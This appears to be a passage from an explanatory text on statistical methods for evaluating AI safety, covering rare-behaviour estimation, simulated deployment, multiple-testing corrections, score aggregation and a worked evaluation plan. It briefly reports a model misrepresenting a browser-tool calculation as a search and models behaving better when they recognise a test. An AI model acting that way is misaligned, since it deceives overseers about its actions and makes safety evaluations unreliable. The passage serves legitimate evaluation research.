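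### Estimating rare behaviour

If a model gives no harmful answer in $n$ independent tries, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, as in the unlearning tests, or about $3/n$ when $n$ is large. If the retrained assistant gave no harmful answers to 100 drug requests, its true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean 300 harmful answers a day if it received 10,000 such requests daily. Ruling out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence level takes about 3 million tries without a failure.

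Repeated sampling shows that models often have a low but nonzero rate of harmful answers to a request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful for 74.0% of them. Mistakes by the judge that classified the answers may account for part of the 74.0%. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never misbehaved. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of the requests, so it must have wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of that model's safe answers.

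Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model gets a weight of one thousandth. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewording of a request could change the probability of misbehaviour by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is weak evidence about others on the same subject.

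Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of answers exceed 1,000 tokens, a tenth of those exceed 2,000 and a tenth of those exceed 4,000, then one answer in 1,000 exceeds 4,000 tokens. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search at each stage for prompts similar to those that have already produced extreme answers. With as few as 200 tests, they estimated the probability of excessively long or repetitive output in ten open models, and of excessive length alone in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their prompts are strings of tokens drawn from an artificial distribution, and they caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

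In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) considered behaviour so rare that a search might never find a prompt that causes it. They proposed fitting a distribution to the model's activations and calculating the probability from that. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, for next tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for prompts often gave estimates of zero. The activation method avoided this but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, and did better than the activation method on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the activation method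 could do better. These experiments predicted single tokens from tiny models, a much simpler task than predicting whether an assistant will help someone do harm.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that the model misbehaves on each prompt, and study how the highest of these probabilities, $p$, rises with the number of prompts. They assume that $-\ln p$ shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third twice more, $p$ reaches 4.6% for 10,000 prompts and 13% for 100,000.

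The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution was too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very far off. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that later users would ask the same kinds of questions. A developer can use forecasts this rough as a warning that a danger may appear after release, but not to reliably confirm that an intervention reduced a rare behaviour by four-fifths, because that is only a factor of five.

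### Why narrow tests are not enough on their own

A slice can reveal only the behaviours that its author thought of. OpenAI's deployment simulation instead samples recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer from each and has the new model write another. Graders then look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared simulated deployment with OpenAI's usual tests on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They considered 13 cases in which the real rate of a behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the usual tests did so in only seven, about what chance would give. Thirteen cases are few, but the result is a reason for caution about using an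 old model's failures to predict how often a new one will fail.

The audit would also have found a habit OpenAI had not anticipated. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of this "calculator hacking" per 100,000 turns, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For that release as a whole, the simulation was no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same. Williams and colleagues froze these forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts used a method that had been updated after the release.

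Representative conversations can't replace narrow tests. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), simulated deployment can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Outside auditors can use public conversations instead of private ones, but the average error rises from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

It is also easy to train a model to pass a narrow test, even by accident. If the company adjusts its assistant until it passes the same 100 drug requests, the assistant may have learned to handle those requests but not others with the same purpose. Fuchi and Takagi found something similar in image generators that no longer responded to Van Gogh's name but still produced images in his style from a description. The company can reduce this risk by having people outside the training team write new prompts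 for the final test.

A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, but almost 100% of the prompts in traditional evaluations such as coding benchmarks. It is therefore worth writing the prompts in a slice to resemble real requests.

Testing many slices separately produces more false alarms, so the results need a correction. An evaluator who runs 50 independent tests at the 5% level should expect 2.5 false alarms when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result needs a $p$-value of 0.001 or lower to be significant. Keeping 80% power then takes about 2.2 times as many prompts per slice as without the correction.

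The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Pope and colleagues use, is less strict. It sorts the 50 $p$-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.001, the second with 0.002 and so on up to 0.05. It then flags every result up to the last one that is below its own threshold. This suits a search for side effects, where a few false leads are acceptable. Bonferroni is safer when a single flagged result would stop a release.

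### Combining the scores

An evaluator who has several narrow scores may still need to combine them into one number. Suppose a model gets 0.95 on three safety scores and 0.10 on a fourth, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the combined score under three common rules and how each responds to a change in one of the four scores.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
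| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The arithmetic mean moves by the same amount whichever score changes, so small gains elsewhere can offset a serious failure. The geometric mean, which Fuchi and Takagi used, responds most to the weakest score, and a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum follows the worst score but does not reflect changes in the others, such as the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 in the last row.

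The minimum also tends to be too low when the scores are noisy. If a model answers 90% of prompts safely in each of 20 slices of 50 prompts, the lowest of the 20 measured scores will be about 81.5% on average. Adding more slices lowers this average further and makes the model seem worse.

For a release decision, a separate threshold for each score is often more informative than any of these rules, because it shows which requirement the model failed. Readers also need the separate scores, whichever rule the evaluator picks.

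### A report on one intervention

The company can plan an evaluation of its retrained assistant. Suppose the old assistant gives harmful answers to about half of the drug requests, refuses 5% of legitimate questions about medicines, and gives unsafe answers to 10% of the other prompts in the safety test and in 1% of ordinary conversations. The minimum detectable effects in the table assume one independent answer per prompt from each assistant, so pairing would usually lower them.

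| Score | Prompts | Minimum detectable effect | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 400 new drug requests | 10 points | A claim about how far the targeted behaviour fell |
| Refusals | 1,000 legitimate questions about medicines | 3 points | A limit on new unnecessary refusals |
| Unsafe answers | 9,900 test prompts on other subjects | 1.2 points | A limit on the average change elsewhere |
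| Unsafe answers | 100,000 recent conversations | 0.12 points | A limit on the average change in ordinary use |
| Differences found by automated search | 200 groups of prompts | Unknown until the company plants changes of known size | A list of side effects to investigate |

Only the first row is an efficacy score. If harmful answers fall from 50% to 10%, the 95% interval for the fall is about 34 to 46 percentage points. The company could say that the retraining greatly reduced harmful answers to requests like these. It could extend that claim to requests in another language, or to users who repeatedly try to get round a refusal, only if the slice included them.

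The next three rows are preservation scores, and the company should set a margin for each before it sees the results. Suppose it accepts a change of up to three points in refusals of legitimate questions, and the rate rises from 5% to 6%. The 90% interval for the change runs from −0.7 to +2.7 points, which is within the margin. The company could then say that the retraining did not raise refusals by three points or more, but not that refusals stayed the same.

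The company doesn't need to correct for the number of tests to claim that the assistant stayed within all three margins, because it can make that claim only if every test passes. It does need a correction if it searches many smaller slices and reports whichever changed.

The ordinary conversations provide almost no evidence of whether the retraining worked. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a drug request, a 40-point fall in the unsafe rate on those requests lowers the overall unsafe rate by 0.04 points, a third of the smallest change this test would usually detect. A flat result on the ordinary conversations would be reassuring about the average effect on users, but it would not suggest that the retraining had failed.

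An empty list from the automated search would show only that the search found no recurring difference on these prompts. The company could make such a result more informative by first checking whether the search finds planted refusals.

The company could not say it had solved the problem, because 40 of the 400 answers were still harmful. If a later version gave no harmful answers in 400, the company could claim a rate below about 0.75% on requests like these. It would need about 30,000 answers without a harmful one to claim a rate below one in 10,000.
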